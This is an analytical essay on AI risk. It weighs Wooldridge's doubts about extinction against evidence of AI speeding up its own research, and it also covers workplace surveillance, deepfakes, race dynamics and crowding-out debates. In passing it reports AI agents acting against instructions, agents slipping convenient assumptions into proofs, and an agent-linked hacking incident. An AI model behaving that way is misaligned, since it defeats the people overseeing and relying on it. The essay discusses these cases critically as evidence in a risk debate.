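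The finding has large gaps, though. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI has done best. Outsiders also cannot check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

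How far this points towards a singularity is a matter of dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the stronger view. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Her calculation starts from the fact that better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute grows at its usual rate and overall progress still doubles, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally, so that

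$$\text{research output} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}.$$

With the same compute, doubling the output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' labour by about ten. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

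Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve. But people are bad at judging this. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, when the tools had lengthened it by 19%. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the result is still a reason not to rely on self-reports.

Tom Davidson, who studies this question at the research organisation Forethought, draws a more cautious conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thinks the METR report suggests that an intelligence explosion is somewhat more likely and that the full automation of AI research is much closer. But he thinks it refutes only the most extreme version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. A lack of computing power for experiments could still limit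 progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential ones. Davidson writes that it "could still go either way".

Davidson's reading seems better, because METR measured roughly one doubling in speed, and one step of a series is little evidence about $k$. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is "not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. So Wooldridge can still reasonably doubt that there will be a singularity, but "deeply implausible" is now too strong a description of AI speeding up its own development, because that has already begun.

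Fast progress supports the premise about speed, but it doesn't show what the machines will aim at or that Anthropic's current models are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low.

### Conflicting goals and early warnings

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a more detailed case against the classic arguments in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. One such argument is that most of the goals a machine could have would be bad for us, so a powerful machine will probably have a bad one. Garfinkel responds with an analogy to aeroplane windows. Most ways of building a plane leave at least one window open. With ten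 windows, only one of the 1,024 combinations of open and closed has them all closed, yet nobody expects to board a plane with an open window. The outcome depends on how the builders choose among the possibilities, and they choose with passengers in mind.

He also doubts that human wishes are too subtle for a machine to learn. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face, but machines learn to do it from examples, and perhaps they can learn what people want in the same way.

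Both points are good, and language models have largely supported the second, since they understand ordinary requests very well. But a system can understand what someone wants and still not do it. Axiom's agents slipped convenient assumptions into their theorems, and the problem was not that they misunderstood English. The comparison with windows also fails in an important way, because an engineer can see whether a window is open, but nobody can yet reliably identify a large model's goals by looking inside it.

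Garfinkel expected gradual progress to help with this. If many capable systems are in use before any is powerful enough to be catastrophic, people should see small failures first and have time to fix the cause. In 2026 OpenAI published several reports of its agents acting against instructions, and METR investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. These incidents make it hard to treat loss of control as pure fiction. Still, an agent that breaks a rule is much less dangerous than one that a whole society cannot stop, and an agent can cause harm by being too persistent without having any lasting goal of its own. The incidents are the kind of warning Garfinkel hoped for, but they are reassuring only if developers fix the causes faster than they make the agents more capable.

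### Impossible, improbable or low priority

Wooldridge argues that AI is unlikely to wipe us out, though his language, especially the word "bullshit", sometimes suggests that he thinks it cannot happen. He described the risk to Bi as one of low probability and very high stakes. In a Guardian interview of 20 May 2026 he said that it was not in his "top five", which is a claim about priority. Someone could agree with that ranking and still think a takeover fairly likely, if they thought five other disasters were likelier or easier to prevent.

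Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, likewise question whether extinction should come first. They argue that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. Garfinkel found the classic arguments weak but still thought AI safety was among the best things to work on, because there were plausible ways to help and very few people were trying.

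A low probability is therefore not enough to make something a low priority. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is

$$0.001 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000{,}000 \text{ lives.}$$

Wooldridge described this argument himself when Bi asked why the fear had gained such a following. He explained that multiplying the probability of the disaster by its size is supposed to show that we should start thinking about it.

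The answer depends heavily on the period in question. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year. If the 0.1% applies to the next ten years, the expected loss from AI is 800,000 lives a year, which is in the same range. Spread over a century, it is 80,000 a year, and road safety looks much more urgent. (Many people who work on existential risk would also count the future generations who would never be born, which makes the loss far larger.)

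One reply is that such probabilities have no sound basis. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) described public alarm at estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. The forum post *ai might kill everyone* put the chance of doom from AI at a few per cent, while a commenter on it put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million, starting from how long a typical mammal species lasts. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 240 million lives at 3% and 800 at one in ten million. When estimates differ by a factor of 300,000, multiplying them by the world's population only makes a guess look precise. It also lets anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster demand our attention, however weak the evidence.

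This is a serious problem for anyone who quotes an exact figure, but it doesn't support a low one. The history of mammals is a poor guide to a danger no mammal has faced before. People who refuse to name a probability still have to decide how much to spend on safety, which commits them to a rough view of the risk. If they can't tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, it makes little sense to act as if it were zero.

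The better reply is that effort may achieve more elsewhere. Eight million is the expected number of deaths, but priorities depend on how many of those deaths a given effort would prevent. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a billion dollars given to them would save about 200,000 people. To match this, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, which is a fortieth of a 0.1% risk. It is hard to say whether it could, and people who agree on the 0.1% can disagree about this.

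Gowers repeats a similar calculation, but starts from a reduction in the risk, when he explains the view of Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be over eight million lives. This assumes that the risk is well above 0.1%, because otherwise they would have to eliminate it entirely. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman, but he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because the stakes were so high and he did not know how worried he ought to be.

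His post gives no evidence that the risk is large, and he says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He asks sceptics to get past "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and have well-known answers. By that test, the comparison with *Frankenstein* is weak, and so is the argument that software develops slowly, now that AI helps to write it. The difficulty of finding new ideas and the shortage of computing power for experiments are better grounds for doubting a singularity. Wooldridge could defend his top five even if the risk turned out to be well above 0.1%, but he would have to show that the other harms are bad enough, and that we can do enough about them, to deserve the next billion dollars more than this risk does.

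## The harms he puts first and the race between AI companies

The risks that Wooldridge says worry him more than extinction are mostly things that companies and governments can already do with AI. He has named different risks in different interviews, so working out his ranking requires combining several of them.

### Surveillance at work, fabricated media and corporate power

In the Guardian in 2023, he worried about software that monitors employees and judges their work. Much of this is already common. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries. About 90% of the American managers said their firm used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures include fairly harmless tools, such as software that records working hours, which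 can help employees prove that they were underpaid. Software that judges employees is more dangerous, because someone who loses a job over a score may be unable to find out how the software reached it. Some of the managers said they could not easily follow the software's logic either.

Fabricated media came up in Wooldridge's 2023 conversation with Jim Al-Khalili. The BBC World Service repeated the programme on 19 February 2024 as Discovery's *The Life Scientific* (2024). Its description warns that science-fiction stories about AI make us overlook "real and present concerns", from deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) to electoral disinformation. These examples are the programme's rather than Wooldridge's, but the description also quotes him calling the most common fears "misplaced".

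A well-known case followed soon afterwards, in January 2024. Two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a fake of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. Biden still won easily, which suggests the call did little damage, but a closer contest would be more vulnerable.

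In the Guardian interview of May 2026 in which he left extinction out of his top five, Wooldridge was more concerned about the power of a few rich companies and their access to health data. Anthropic's value rose above $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to a Channel 4 News report that Kennedy (2026) cites in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. In November 2023, NHS England gave a group of companies led by the American firm Palantir a seven-year contract worth up to £330 million for a platform that joins up data from different parts of the health service. Palantir may use the data only as the NHS instructs, which is a safeguard, but a health service that depends on one company's software may find it hard to leave if the company raises its prices or changes its terms.

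There is a good case for public effort against these harms because they are already happening and some of the remedies are cheap. Since February 2025, for example, the European Union has banned software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It is harder to judge how bad the harms are, because there is no obvious way to weigh an unfair dismissal or a misled voter against even a small chance of extinction.

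### A disaster caused by haste

Wooldridge's prize lecture of 18 February 2026 was titled "This Is Not the AI We Were Promised". Hertford College reports that he stressed it was not a critique of AI, and that he ended by calling the safe and effective use of these systems one of the most important technological challenges. The press coverage was more alarming. *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, reports that he argued commercial pressure could lead to a major disaster and predicted that one will happen. The article's examples are a lethal software update for autonomous vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. Such a failure could permanently damage public trust in AI. Neither Hertford's account nor the Royal Society's abstract mentions this warning.

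The example of the update shows why haste matters. Suppose a new version of the driving software has a fault that causes a fatal crash once in every million miles. If the company tests it for 100,000 miles, there is about a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong and the update goes out. With 100,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day, the fault then kills about ten people a day until someone finds the cause. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one such crash in testing, the company would have to drive about three million miles, and a competitor might release its own update in the meantime. (Simulation makes this cheaper, but only for faults that the simulator can reproduce.)

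Wooldridge distrusts bold forecasts, but this is one, and it is hard to prove wrong because it has no date. Still, it could come true through a familiar kind of mistake in widely used software, without any breakthrough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, disagrees with Wooldridge about extinction and thinks AI could threaten mankind, but he supports this forecast and warned Kennedy that an AI "Chernobyl" is coming. The comparison fits Wooldridge's worry about the industry's future quite well, since Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after the Chernobyl accident and the country then closed its reactors.

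### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Wooldridge explains the haste with game theory, the subject of his 2026 book, *Life Lessons from Game Theory*. He treats the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two firms each decide whether to hold back, which means testing for longer before release, or to race. With some made-up payoffs (firm A's comes first in each pair), the game looks like this:

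| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. This can happen without either firm being reckless or greedy, since even a firm that sincerely worries about safety faces the same choice if these are its payoffs.

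Now suppose that a firm that races alone gets only 2, perhaps because customers avoid it or it has to pay a penalty of 3. If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Mutual restraint has become stable, since neither firm gains by breaking it. But mutual racing is stable too, because a firm that holds back while its rival races still gets 0 instead of 1. If A thinks there is a chance $p$ that B will hold back, A expects $3p$ from holding back and $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$ from racing. Holding back is better when

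$$3p > 1 + p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So an agreement can work, but only if each firm thinks the other will probably keep it. That requires some way of checking.

A regulator can remove the need for trust by penalising racing whether or not the other firm races. In the original game, any expected penalty above 2 makes holding back the better choice in both columns. If the regulator catches only one racing firm in four, the fine itself has to exceed 8, which is more than a firm could have won by being the only one to race. With better inspection, a smaller fine would be enough.

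### How well real firms fit the model

Real firms face each other again and again, so they can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races forever. If $\delta$ is the chance that there will be another round, holding back is worth at least as much as racing when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which works out as $\delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. With even odds of another round, then, two firms could keep to an agreement without any regulator.

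Whether the threat of later punishment restrains the firms depends on what they believe about the future. If they think the first to build superintelligence will win everything, they will see the next round as the last one that matters, and the threat will not restrain them. If they share Wooldridge's doubts about a singularity, they have more reason to cooperate. Cooperation is also difficult in practice because firms can train models in secret, there are more than two of them, some are in countries that distrust each other, and competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down.

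A more basic problem is that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, both firms lose by racing. But if investors reward them for it and most of the harm falls on the public, each might get 4 when both race. The firms would then have no reason to want an agreement, and only outsiders could stop them. Kennedy's article links to a report that Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had backed a call to slow down from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. That is some evidence against this reading, since firms that would rather get 3 than 1 but won't stop alone would be expected to back such a call. But a firm gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown until one actually has to happen.

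People who fear extinction rely on the same race. They add a chance of catastrophe to the payoffs, but a firm will still race if it bears only a small part of the harm or thinks its rival will race anyway. Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, argues that we cannot rely on a handful of technology companies to prevent a disaster that threatens humanity. This is awkward for Wooldridge, because one premise of the argument for extinction is that we may be unable to stop a dangerous AI, and his account of the race explains well why firms might fail to stop in time.

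### Regulation and moral agency

The chapter list for Wooldridge's conversation with Bi in March 2025 includes "The Right Way to do AI Regulation", which suggests that he thinks some regulation is needed. The harms he puts first come from particular uses of AI, which favours regulating those uses. A government could require employers to explain dismissals that relied on software, or campaigns to label fabricated videos, without having to decide which models are dangerous.

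But his own account of the race is a strong reason not to stop there. A law about dismissals does not change what an AI company gains by releasing a model before its rivals do. To change that, a government would need rules for developers, such as independent tests before release. The lethal update is another reason for such rules, because misuse of the software could be punished only after people had died.

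Another heading in the list is "Why Machines Can't Be Moral Agents". A moral agent is usually someone we can reasonably hold responsible for what they do. One practical reason to deny that machines are moral agents is that blaming them achieves little. Unlike its makers, the hospital robot has no money to compensate a patient it injures and no fear of punishment. Holding the robot responsible might also give its makers an excuse.

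The philosopher Peter Railton is more hopeful about machines. In a lecture published by the University of Oxford (2022), he argued that artificial agents could be sensitive to the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. He hoped this would be a source of trust between people and machines, and among machines. If he is right, a robot that notices a patient in distress and stops is doing part of what a moral agent does, even if we would never put it on trial. Its makers would not necessarily escape blame. Employees are moral agents, and courts still make employers pay for harm their staff cause at work. The worry about excuses is therefore a good reason to have clear liability laws, but it doesn't settle whether machines can be moral agents.

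### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Wooldridge told Bi that when the singularity comes up in serious debate about risk, it tends to "suck all the oxygen out of the room", a phrase he borrowed from a colleague. Many critics agree. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks that outsized attention to superintelligence makes it harder to govern models that need rules now.

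The best test of the claim so far concerns the general public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the US and the rest in Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, and participants in later studies also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

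The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second study, participants who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The reported p-value for that difference implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely.

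This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and public alarm has grown a great deal since 2024. The rating scales may also be crude. Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is strange if they took the question literally, because the existential risks involved catastrophe for humanity.

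More importantly, participants using a rating scale can give every risk nine out of ten, but parliaments with limited time and foundations with limited budgets have to choose which risks to prioritise. An overview of research on how people humanise AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), draws the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

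Politicians did discuss extinction. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that the question reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Britain also set up an institute to study the risks of advanced AI but passed no general law on AI, which looks a bit as if worries about extinction had crowded out nearer concerns. However, the House of Lords was holding an inquiry into language models at the time, with Wooldridge as specialist adviser. The Lords did not rule out catastrophe, but *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that they called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that these must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

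The European Union is a better test because it did legislate. Its negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, a month after the British summit, when talk of extinction was widespread. The act includes the ban on reading employees' emotions, a duty to label deepfakes, and obligations for the most capable models. Talk of extinction apparently did not keep the negotiators from addressing other harms.

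In the US, the obstacle looks different. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026) contrasts the president with the British minister Louise Haigh, who was preparing to urge governments to listen to the experts. Because Trump thinks the danger is a hoax, a preoccupation with extinction can't be why he neglects other harms. He opposes much AI regulation, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order to challenge state laws on AI.

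Bi claimed in the interview that existential risk takes the dominant share of funding and talent, but gave no figures, and there is little evidence on how funding is divided. One of the clearest recent losses for research on Wooldridge's nearer-term harms was unrelated to extinction risk. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced that it would stop supporting research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to restrict free speech, and it cancelled grants.

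*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, shows how much must be true for the crowding-out claim to hold. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. For this to support their claim, the talk must have caused hype and investment to grow, and that growth must have drawn effort away from present harms. A simpler explanation, the paper suggests, is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. The paper also points out that companies pay close attention to immediate harms because these damage their brands. Crowding out could still have happened in a particular ministry or foundation, but someone would need to show that it did.

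Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, two of Wooldridge's colleagues at Oxford, have long sided with him in this argument. In *No need to wait for the future* (2023), they responded to Hinton's warnings by asking people to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. In *AI's existential crisis* (2026), they argue instead that if AI companies think their products could endanger humanity, the people whose money and data sustain the industry should ask for more than a promise of economic growth.

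That argument holds whether or not the warnings are true, and it makes talk of extinction a reason to hold companies to account. Both camps could also support some of the resulting demands. If AI companies had to report serious incidents promptly, a hospital would find out sooner that an AI agent had exposed its patients' records, and people worried about losing control of such agents would also want to know quickly.
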